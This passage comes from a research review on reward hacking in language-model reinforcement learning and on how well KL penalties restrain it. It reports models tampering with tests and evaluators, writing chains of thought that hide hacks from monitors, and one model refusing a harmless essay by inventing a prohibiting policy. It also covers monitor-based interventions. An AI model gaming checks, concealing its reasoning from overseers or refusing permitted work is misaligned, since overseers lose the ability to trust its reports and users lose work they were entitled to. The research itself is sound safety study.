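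The scoring program accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer for each prompt. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. This changed how many prompts a wrong answer worked on, but not the total number of accepted errors. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on supervised targets that put 3% of the probability on the accepted wrong answers. The model was then right 44.1% of the time, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of its accepted answers, averaged over prompts.

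They then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with ten random seeds and no KL penalty. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, wrong answers fell to 2.5% of accepted answers and accuracy reached 97.4%. When one wrong answer worked on every prompt, wrong answers made up 16.0% of accepted answers and accuracy was 84.0%. The exact optimum would have left the share of wrong answers at its starting value in both cases.

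The 16.0% is an unreliable average, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting share. Li and colleagues had chosen the smallest learning rate that came close to the highest reward. With a learning rate three times as high, or with a different training algorithm, the widely accepted answer clearly gained:

| Training setup | Change when each wrong answer works on 1 prompt | Change when one wrong answer works on all 64 |
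|---|---|---|
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.001 | −10 points | +3 points |
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.003 | −10 points | +60 points |
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.01 | +21 points | +87 points |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10 points | +66 points |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.3 | −8 points | +87 points |

The changes are in the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01, even the narrowly accepted answers gained, so training doesn't always suppress them. But in every row, the widely accepted answer ended up with the larger share. Under plain gradient descent, the widely accepted answer replaced the correct answers entirely, so accuracy fell to zero.

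This happens because training compares each answer with the average reward for its prompt. Training makes the wrong answer more likely on prompts where it is accepted and less likely where it is rejected, and shared weights carry both effects over to other prompts. If the answer is accepted on only a few prompts, rejections on the others tend to make it less likely, but if it is accepted on nearly all of them, the increases reinforce one another.

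To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the same transformer. The results then no longer depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer. When the same wrong answer worked on every prompt, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy, and the share of wrong answers fell by 9 points. This is strong evidence that the shared weights caused the dependence, at least in this small model.

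Li and colleagues also derive an approximate condition for when learning on some prompts makes a hack more likely on others. This happens when the fraction of the hack's probability that falls on prompts where it passes exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The fraction weights each prompt by how strongly learning on it affects the others. On hard tasks the pass rate is low, so even a hack that works on a minority of tasks can spread. As the pass rate rises, training may start to suppress a hack that it reinforced earlier. The condition describes only one of several effects, and the rest are about as large.

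This is the strongest theoretical support for the weak-penalty hypothesis. One of o3's hacks replaced an evaluator with a function that reported every problem as solved. The same hack could work on many coding tasks where the model can edit the evaluator. Without a KL penalty, each such task would reinforce the hack, and because the model uses the same weights for every task, it would also hack more on tasks it could have solved honestly. Nothing in the objective would pull the model back toward its original mix of hacks and honest solutions. Its hack rate on easy tasks could then rise far above the 0.45% in the worked example, even though the exact optimum stays at 0.45% for any small positive β.

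The prediction for special-casing is less clear. Returning one particular expected value works on one task, so training might suppress it. But a model could learn the general strategy of returning whatever value the test checks for, which would work on many tasks. The multiplication experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each answer is only two digits long and a shared error has to be the same string.

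Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty, which pulled the model back toward the reference mix, as the formula predicts. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, this made the model less accurate. Raising β to 0.3 undid the 10-point reduction in wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Most of that loss comes from restoring the original mix, because a model can't be more than about 87% accurate if 12.8% of its accepted answers are wrong.

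For a hack that works everywhere, the same pull should help, because the reference mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Li and colleagues' experiment with β didn't test this case well, because it used a learning rate of 0.001, at which the widely accepted answer had gained only 3 points on average, less than the standard error. A more informative test would use the higher learning rate, where the answer gained 60 points, and find the smallest β that prevents that gain.

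A developer could also remove the loophole. Li and colleagues trained a model with a scoring program that accepted two kinds of error, one shared by every prompt and the other scattered across prompts. They compared two corrections to the program that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate.

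## Experiments that varied the strength of the KL penalty

At the values of β that open recipes disclose, the exact optimum still allows plenty of hacking on tasks that a model can't solve honestly. Real training can miss that optimum, so the prediction needs testing. The direct test is to train the same model several times on the same flawed tasks, changing only the KL penalty, and count the hacks. UK AISI has done this for code. Other groups have done it with language models as judges, and some found that the penalty helped a great deal.

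### Coding tasks with three loopholes

In its first sweep, from March 2026, the institute trained four open models: the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems whose scoring had three loopholes. A model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that made the test framework report success. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests, whether or not it used a loophole, and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format.

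The prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. The institute trained each of the four models with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all of them learned to hack at most of these values. In one exception, OLMo 32B learned to hack and then stopped. That may have been temporary, because in several long runs the reward collapsed to near zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The institute can't explain these collapses, so the exception is weak evidence that a KL penalty prevents hacking.

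Two runs of OLMo 7B that differed only in the KL penalty coefficient β (0 and 0.02) had similar hack rates. A wider sweep on OLMo 32B included β = 0.1 and several ways of describing the hacks. In that sweep, hacking appeared most consistently with a low β and a detailed description, and it appeared sooner when β was lower. The penalty seems to have delayed hacking more than it prevented it. A delay can still keep the hack rate low if the developer stops training before the hack takes over, so a low rate in a finished model could reflect a short run as much as a strong penalty.

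Removing the penalty did not always lead to hacking either. In another experiment, the institute removed the description from the prompt and instead trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks before running reinforcement learning at β = 0, with two seeds per model. Both OLMo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models did learn to hack when the description was put back in the prompt.

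Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, got a different result with GPT-OSS 120B. They never told the model about the hacks, but it reliably learned to hack when they trained it on a more varied set of flawed coding environments, in an order chosen to encourage exploration. Neither experiment used a KL penalty, so the difference must come from something else, most likely the tasks or the earlier training on documents.

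*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies training against language model judges. It suggests that a model's exposure to an exploit, meaning how often the model samples the exploit and earns reward for it, should determine how soon the exploit takes hold. In the paper's experiments, exposure predicted which loophole a model exploited first. A KL penalty can do little about exposure at the start of training, because the trained model and its reference model are then identical and there is no divergence to penalize.

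### Tasks with almost no honest reward

The penalty had little chance to help on UK AISI's tasks, because the institute kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. If the hack always works, a model that stopped using it would lose at least 98% of the reward for passing tests. The penalty was small by comparison, contributing roughly 2–3% of the total loss at β = 0.02.

A model would lose little reward by giving up the hack on problems it can usually solve. When honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the threshold calculation put the critical β near 0.007, between the institute's two nonzero values. The same sweep on easier problems might therefore show heavy hacking at 0.005 and very little at 0.02.

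The difficulty of the tasks also affects what we can infer from the sweep about the models of 2025. A penalty of this size would probably not have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from learning to special-case tests on problems it couldn't solve. But we can infer little about whether a penalty would have stopped Claude from faking test results in the C++ program, where it already had a good honest solution.

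### What the penalty did to the reasoning

In June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison, training models with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.02 and with no penalty. It used three seeds for OLMo 32B and one for Qwen 2.5 32B. The models learned to hack in both conditions. A language model then checked whether each chain of thought matched the code that followed, and marked the reasoning as unfaithful if it worked toward an honest solution but the code exploited a loophole.

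OLMo's reasoning was less faithful with the KL penalty in all three seeds. Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The penalty did not make the models hack less, but a developer who relied on reading the chain of thought would have caught fewer hacks in the models trained with it.

The institute's explanation is that the tests score only the code, while the KL penalty also covers the reasoning tokens. A model that has already learned a hack can write it without reasoning about it first, so the test reward doesn't favour one kind of reasoning over another. The KL penalty does, because the reference model's reasoning usually reads like an attempt to solve the problem. The penalty therefore falls on plans to cheat and not on ordinary problem-solving. It is too weak to remove the hack from the code, because the test reward favours the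 hack, but it can still change the reasoning because the test reward doesn't oppose that change.

To test this, the institute applied the penalty only to the code, not the reasoning, which cut the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly in half. The penalty on reasoning tokens therefore seems to be a large part of the cause, but something else must explain the rest. Memorization may contribute, since the same three hacks worked on every problem and a model could learn them by rote. The institute doubts that this is the main cause, because OLMo learned the same hacks without a penalty and described them in its reasoning. Qwen's 70% without a penalty suggests that the starting model matters.

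Such a shift wouldn't follow from the exact optimum alone, because announced and unannounced hacks earn the same reward. The reference model may already have rarely announced its hacks when instructed not to hack. Or the token-by-token penalty may discourage an unusual sentence in the reasoning without accounting for how much more surprising the hack becomes after honest-looking work.

The institute could also make the reasoning faithful by subtracting 0.5 points whenever the monitor found a mismatch, while passing earned 4 points. It warns that training on a score that depends on the monitor might teach a model to satisfy the monitor in an unintended way.

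Models that described their hacks in their reasoning showed about three times the misalignment rate of the others on separate tests, which included chances to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. This held for models trained without a penalty and for models trained with the penalty plus the reward for faithfulness. Changing β could therefore affect how a model behaves outside its training tasks even when it doesn't change the hack rate in training.

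### Penalties against a learned judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied β in training where a language model graded the answers. Such a judge can have any number of obscure loopholes, unlike a test suite with a few clear ones. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to answer general requests, with rewards from a judge based on Qwen3-14B. They had fine-tuned this judge to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a stronger judge, GPT-OSS 120B. They did not use the stronger judge to train the Llama model, so they could use it to check the results.

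One paper compared KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge than the one used in training showed similar reward hacking at every value. In the paper's main runs, which used no penalty, reward hacking meant that the training judge's scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores eventually fell.

Changing the judge made more difference than changing β. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and when the training judge reasoned before giving a score, the trained models also scored well with the stronger judge. But the best of these models had learned a more effective hack. When asked to write a 350-word essay about habits, the Llama model refused, invented a policy that prohibited the essay, and added a note praising its own refusal. GPT-OSS 120B gave such answers high scores, so the stronger judge doesn't catch every hack, and the β sweep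 could have missed hacks that both judges scored highly.

The sweep's result matches that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used the same design in 2022 with a stronger reward model standing in for the true goal. According to Liu and colleagues, the KL penalty in that earlier study brought no measurable improvement in the stronger model's scores.

The penalty helped in other experiments with learned rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports much better results with a penalty than without one when training used an ordinary reward model. The penalty was no longer necessary once the reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, removing regularization also made results much worse.

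*ODIN* (2024) studied models that raised their scores by writing longer answers. A larger β prevented the excessive length, but it also kept the model closer to its starting point and worsened its win score. The penalty made little difference once the researchers capped the reward. Both papers suggest that a developer who improves the reward needs the penalty less, so setting β = 0 isn't necessarily careless.

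### Where the penalty prevented a collapse

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, reports the largest benefit. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge the answers. The trained models learned to confuse the judge by using excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge could see the correct solution.

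The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. After training, it solved 1.9% without a KL penalty and 55.5% with one (β = 0.05). The gap is far too large to be noise in the test, but each condition had only one run, and training runs can collapse for other reasons. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which had three seeds, accuracy was 20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it. The seeds varied enough that this difference could be due to chance.

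When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty no longer helped. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, and the larger model's was nearly the same either way (72.9% and 72.4%). Because the models and problems were the same, this is the paper's best evidence that a penalty's usefulness depends on the reward. However, the researchers took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments and didn't tune it for math, so a smaller β might have reduced the smaller model's accuracy less.

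Ackermann and colleagues also compared the penalty with reference resets. On a set of general instructions, they measured the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4.1 model chose the trained model's answer over a reference answer. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a fixed penalty and 49.2% with resets. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets beat the fixed penalty in only one of three repeats. Resets did better on summarization, raising a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Both methods usually beat training without regularization, but neither was reliably better than the other.

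Gradient regularization did better still in most comparisons. It drops the KL penalty and charges the model for the size of its own gradient, the direction and rate at which changing the weights would raise the reward:

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to avoid steep regions. The idea is that many hacks sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the answer loses most of the reward, while honest solutions sit on a broad plateau. Consistent with this, the gradient grew as accuracy fell in the runs where the model fooled the judge. With gradient regularization, the larger model reached 67.8% under the judge and 75.7% under the program, both higher than with the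 KL penalty.

The method may be less useful against test tampering. According to the paper, gradient regularization could even encourage a hack that sits on a plateau of its own. Exiting with a success code looks like such a hack, because it passes every test whatever the rest of the program does. The paper reports no tests of the method on coding loopholes.

These results give outsiders another reason not to judge how much a model hacks by β alone. A developer that used gradient regularization would have β = 0, yet its model might hack less than one trained with a KL penalty.

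### A penalty on the prompt alone

A language model predicts the next token at every position, including those in the prompt. Training on answers also changes the model's predictions on the prompt, because it uses the same weights for both. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, adds a KL penalty that keeps the predictions on the prompt close to the reference model's but doesn't apply to the answers.

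On three tasks of different sizes, this kept hack rates under 3%, while standard training produced rates of up to 100%. Accuracy on the real goal was as high or higher. This is the largest reduction in hacking from anything called a KL penalty in the experiments here.

Unlike ordinary KL anchoring, the prompt penalty does not penalize any answer, so a model could in principle keep all its predictions on the prompt unchanged and still hack every time. If the method works, it must be because training normally produces hacking by changing how the model represents the task.

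As evidence, the paper reports that swapping the internal activations on the prompt between models could transfer or reduce hacking. Steering those activations directly also gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy than steering the activations on the answer.

The result supports the general idea that keeping part of a model near its starting point can prevent hacking. It provides much less support for the claim about o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which concerns the usual penalty on answers. The headline figures compare the prompt penalty with standard training, so they don't show how the usual penalty would have performed on the same tasks.

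### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much reward a model could earn without hacking. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a judge, the penalty made a huge difference to a Qwen model that could already solve 37.5% of the problems, and little or none to another that started at 3.0%. UK AISI's models started below 2% and learned to hack with or without the penalty. This pattern fits the idea that a penalty can keep a model working honestly only if honest work earns enough reward. That reading is tentative because the two Qwen models also differed in size and the larger one had a single run per condition.

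The penalties also differed in strength by more than their β values suggest. Ackermann and colleagues used an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a fully correct answer scored 2 points more than a wrong one. UK AISI used DAPO, which normally does divide. When 2% of answers pass, the division stretches the gap between a pass and a failure to about 7:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.02\times 0.98}}\approx 7.1$$

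Relative to this gap, a β of 0.02 is about nine times weaker than a β of 0.05 is relative to a gap of 2. Once half the answers pass, it is only 2.5 times weaker. A penalty in UK AISI's setup was therefore weakest while the hack was still rare, when the hack would have been easiest to stop.

The penalty's effect also depends on the form of the hack. A string of brackets and invented tags contains many tokens that the reference model would hardly ever write, and each adds to the KL divergence. A command that exits the program is only a few ordinary tokens long. The same β can therefore penalize strange text that fools a judge much more than a short piece of code that exploits a test suite. That would help explain why the penalty stopped the math model from exploiting its judge but didn't stop the coding models from exploiting their tests.

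None of this fully explains why hacking remained in the sweep by Liu and colleagues, where the judge was a language model, their Llama model could answer the requests honestly, and β went up to 0.1. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, and if a penalty only slows hacking, a longer run gives the hacking more time to develop. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their runs on general instructions early, when the win rate in training suggested they should. To test whether training length explains the disagreement, someone would have to report the hack rate at several points in training for each β.

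### From small open models to frontier training

The controlled comparisons of β used models with at most 120 billion parameters, and most had 32 billion or fewer. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model from Moonshot, without a KL penalty, and it learned to hack. They did not train it with a penalty for comparison, so the result shows that hacking can arise in larger models at β = 0 but not how a larger β would have affected it.

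Yudelson and Ivanov's work is more useful for judging whether UK AISI's three loopholes were too simple. Those loopholes worked on every problem, and the mechanism Li and colleagues described would make such hacks especially likely to spread. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to build an environment in which no single hack always worked, but both models found one anyway, by replacing programs such as the command shell with dummies that always exit successfully. That hack didn't become the most common one, though it might have with longer training. Universal loopholes may therefore be hard to avoid in realistic coding tasks. Anthropic had found UK AISI's three hacks in its own production training.

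Some of the institute's other findings probably apply to frontier models better than others. Its account of hidden hacking requires a model to find an exploit without reasoning about it. In a separate check on several benchmarks with known exploits, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini could almost always do this, so that part of the mechanism is plausible for frontier models. But the institute told its models about the hacks, which makes hacking easier to learn than it would be for a model that has to discover them. It also trained small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole model, which may have limited the drift.

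Frontier developers also train on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, with many kinds of reward. Within a single run, a penalty could prevent hacking on the easy tasks but not on the hard coding tasks, and none of these experiments measured that. The experiments do give good reason to think that a β of 0.02 does not guarantee that a model won't hack, so o3 could have learned to hack under a penalty of that size. But we can't infer from them how often a frontier model would hack at a given β.

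| Experiment | Model | Task and source of reward | Penalties compared | Seeds per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, first sweep | OLMo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Contest programming, tests with three loopholes | β = 0, 0.005, 0.02 | Not stated | All models hacked at most values |
| UK AISI, follow-up | OLMo 3 32B | Same | β = 0, 0.02 | 3 | Hacking at both values, reasoning less faithful with the penalty |
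| UK AISI, follow-up | Qwen 2.5 32B | Same | β = 0, 0.02 | 1 | Hacking at both values, unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% to nearly 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | General requests, language model judge | β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Not stated | Similar hacking at every value |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Math, language model judge | β = 0, 0.05 | 1 | Accuracy 1.9% without the penalty, 55.5% with it |
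| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Math, language model judge | β = 0, 0.05 | 3 | Accuracy 20.7% without, 24.2% with |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Math, program | β = 0, 0.05 | 1 | Accuracy 72.9% without, 72.4% with |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Math, program | β = 0, 0.05 | 3 | Accuracy 52.1% without, 44.2% with |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* | – | Three reward hacking tasks | Standard training, KL penalty on the prompt only | – | Hack rates up to 100% with standard training, under 3% with the prompt penalty |

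## Other causes that produce the same behaviour

In the experiments on coding tasks, models learned to hack both with a small KL penalty and without one. Several other parts of a training recipe can determine whether a model hacks, even when β stays the same. Any of them could have produced the hacking in o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whatever penalty OpenAI and Anthropic used.

### Flaws in the reward

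Training reinforces a hack only if the hack earns reward, so the most obvious alternative cause is a loophole in the scoring program. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested this in *Steering RL Training* with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. In one version of the training environment, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining one with the same name in its answer. The other version had no loophole and didn't mention the function.

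Before training, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training with the loophole, it hacked in about 79% of them. After the same amount of training without the loophole, it hacked in about 0%, even when the test problems offered the loophole. These tests used a different name for the function, so the model that learned to hack hadn't just memorized one name.

In another 14% of its answers, the model trained with the loophole replaced the test function even though it also solved the problem correctly, so the hack added nothing to its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly faked test results in a C++ program for which it already had a good solution. Qwen's behaviour suggests that ordinary training on a loophole is enough to create such a habit.

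The 2025 post doesn't list β. Its successor, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used the same model, algorithm and learning rate, with β = 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The earlier runs probably had a similar penalty. In the later study, all ten runs on the standard problems learned to hack. The training settings were the same with and without the loophole, so the penalty can't explain why only the version with the loophole produced hacking. Someone who saw only the finished models might have guessed that one was trained with a strong penalty and the other with none.

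A penalty this small was unlikely to stop the hack. Raising the hacking rate from 0.09% to 79% takes about 5 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.001, that subtracts 0.005 from the objective, while a passing answer earned 3 points. The result therefore shows that a model can hack under a penalty that a major developer has used, but not that it would hack under a strong one.

A reward can also be flawed without any bug in the code. In another of their environments, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen to write short biographies, using the sum of its scores for detail, factual correctness and quality as the reward. With equal weights, correctness rose from 0.23 to 0.49 and detail from 0.30 to 0.37. When they doubled the weight on detail, the detail score rose to 0.96 and correctness fell to 0.11, because the model filled its biographies with invented dates, names and awards. The second formula would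 not have looked obviously wrong to someone comparing the two. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that models often learned to exploit loopholes without being told to, in four games that included opportunities to tamper with the reward and to grade their own work.

Commercial training has had such flaws too. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack in Anthropic's production training environments also became misaligned more broadly. Wong and colleagues class the study with experiments that used prompts or fine-tuning to prime the model to hack. It therefore shows that Anthropic's environments contained flaws a model could exploit, but not how easily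 an unprimed model would have found them.

The study would apply directly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet if that model had also been trained in those environments, but *Steering RL Training* describes the study's model only as an unnamed larger one, which doesn't establish that. Even so, a flawed reward is a documented cause of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, so at least some of the model's training tasks must have rewarded special cases. The idea that a weak KL penalty contributed is conjecture.

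The two causes can act together. A penalty can only hold back a hack that the reward encourages, so the weak-penalty hypothesis can only explain why a loophole had such a large effect. Supporting it would require showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than it would have if trained on the same flawed tasks with a larger β.

### Tasks too hard to solve honestly

A model is more likely to exploit a loophole when it has no other way to earn reward. Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task by training Qwen on three sets of 992 programming problems. Qwen initially solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. It learned to hack in all ten runs on the hard set, compared with six of ten on the easy set.

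If difficulty had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about 9% of the time. The timing is more convincing, because hacking began on average 70 steps later on the easy set, which would be very unlikely by chance. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the hacking.

The researchers' counting method may exaggerate the delay. They classed a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers, and easy problems produce more correct answers, so runs on them need more hacks to reach that threshold. This is less likely to explain the four easy runs that never reached it, because in these experiments hacking usually spread to most answers once it took hold.

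Easy and hard problems differ in other ways, such as the length of their solutions. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) varied the honest reward while keeping the problems the same. They trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and let them rewrite the test function. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to successful hacking sooner. This is the best evidence that scarce honest reward itself promotes hacking.

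On medium and hard problems, the models tried hacking in two separate periods, and this pattern held across five seeds for each model. During roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept real checks, which their own solutions failed. They then mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, having had little success, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that couldn't fail. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama 78.9%. When Wu and Tang substituted easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama solved fewer of them and did return to it.

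A developer who tested either model at step 20 would have concluded that it had tried cheating and then stopped, as OLMo 32B seemed to do in UK AISI's first sweep.

The evidence for the same tendency in frontier models is weaker. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for solutions to science and mathematics problems that reached the right answer by guessing or numerical search instead of the derivation the problem called for. The rate rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The paper's automatic judge caught only about 61% of the cases that human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. But guessing an answer is very different from tampering with a test, and the three sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not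 explain the whole increase.

Models hacked more on easier tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but that benchmark tests models after training, and the difficulty of tasks during training affects what models learn. Training on hard problems could give a model a strong tendency to hack that shows most clearly on easy ones.

Developers have good reason to use hard problems, because a model learns nothing from those it always solves. As models improve, developers have to find harder tasks, so a developer could keep β fixed from one model to the next and still get more hacking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its model could solve its training tasks at the start of training.

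### Habits learned before reinforcement learning

A model may already have a slight tendency to hack when reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how a developer could introduce this tendency by accident. In its task, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns one file with the solution and one with the test, and can cheat by changing either. A separate check, hidden from the model during training, shows whether it really solved the problem.

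Of eight open models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the other models supervised fine-tuning first, using solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They kept only the solutions that passed the tests, a common way to clean such data, but successful hacks also pass. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples (about 1.2%) were hacks.

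The models still almost never hacked after fine-tuning, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B hacked in more than 96% of final tests. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack.

This comparison alone can't show that the hacks in the data were responsible, since fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples might also change how a model behaves in later training. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on three smaller models, using 2,000 examples each time but varying the share of hacks. In all three models, hacking rose sharply later in training when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final hack rate was about 19% with the smallest share and roughly 45% to 52% with the larger ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and all versions ended near 80%.

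A KL penalty offers less protection against reward hacking when the reference model already hacks. If the fine-tuned model hacked at the same 1.2% rate as its training examples, the threshold β for a task it can't solve would be about 0.23, compared with the 0.14 calculated for a hack with a probability of 0.09%. The developer would need a stronger penalty to stop the contaminated model from hacking, even though the contamination is too small to notice in an ordinary test.

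Outsiders might be able to recognize imitation of training data by the form of the hack. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, nearly always cheated by making the test function return True, one of the methods in those solutions. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the data may not be the only reason they cheated differently. But if a new model used the same unusual trick as the model that wrote its training data, imitation would be a better explanation than a weak KL penalty.

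Anthropic lists internally generated data among the sources for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but does not describe it. If some of this data was code that an earlier model wrote to pass flawed tests, the new model could have learned hacks from it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits learned by one model can spread to another that trains on its output. Whether this happened at Anthropic is unknown.

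The choice of starting model also matters. EleutherAI, an open research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack through reinforcement learning, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to hack when asked to find exploits, each succeeding about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

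Qwen models do not always resist reward hacking. In Wong and colleagues' experiments on hard problems, Qwen3-4B learned to replace the test function in every run. Part of the reason may be that one hack worked on every problem in their environment, whereas EleutherAI's problems needed many different ones. A hack that works nearly everywhere spreads more easily because the model uses the same weights for every problem. In UK AISI's experiments, OLMo models picked up hacks from synthetic documents but GPT-OSS models did not. Two companies could therefore use the same penalty and the same flawed tasks and still get different hack rates because they started from different models.

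### More reinforcement learning on more varied tasks

OpenAI describes o3's reinforcement learning as large-scale. A longer run gives a model more chances to find a loophole, and training on many kinds of task may also change which habits it learns. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)* analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose that during training each answer becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The equation then takes a simple form:

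$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $z$ measures some trait of an answer, for example 1 if it contains a hack and 0 if it doesn't. A trait becomes more common whenever answers with that trait get above-average reward, even if the reward doesn't measure the trait. In the paper's simulation of GRPO, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively. A trait that appeared in no answer couldn't change.

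If a hack always passes and the model uses it with probability $p$, and honest attempts pass with probability $h$, the covariance between hacking and passing is $p(1-p)(1-h)$. The same rare hack therefore spreads 16 times as fast when honest attempts pass 20% of the time as when they pass 95% of the time. A KL penalty would subtract β times the covariance between hacking and the log probability ratio, which is zero at the start of training.

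The equation also suggests why variety could matter. If a developer trains on 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced during about 1% of the training, while a general habit of working out what the scorer checks and aiming for that can be reinforced in all of them. Adding environments without adding compute leaves less training for each such trick but doesn't weaken the general habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal account of such pressures and predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies such as seeking reward.

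*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where reasoning about reward can start out extremely rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The post offers this only as a hypothesis about real models.

Experiments with real models support part of this account. When Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of flawed coding tasks, the hacking carried over to new, differently structured environments. Both models also sought reward more than they had before training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. Apollo Research measured how far a model changes its behaviour to suit what it believes its grader prefers. The average shift was 33% for GPT-OSS 120B and 86% for a version trained to hack.

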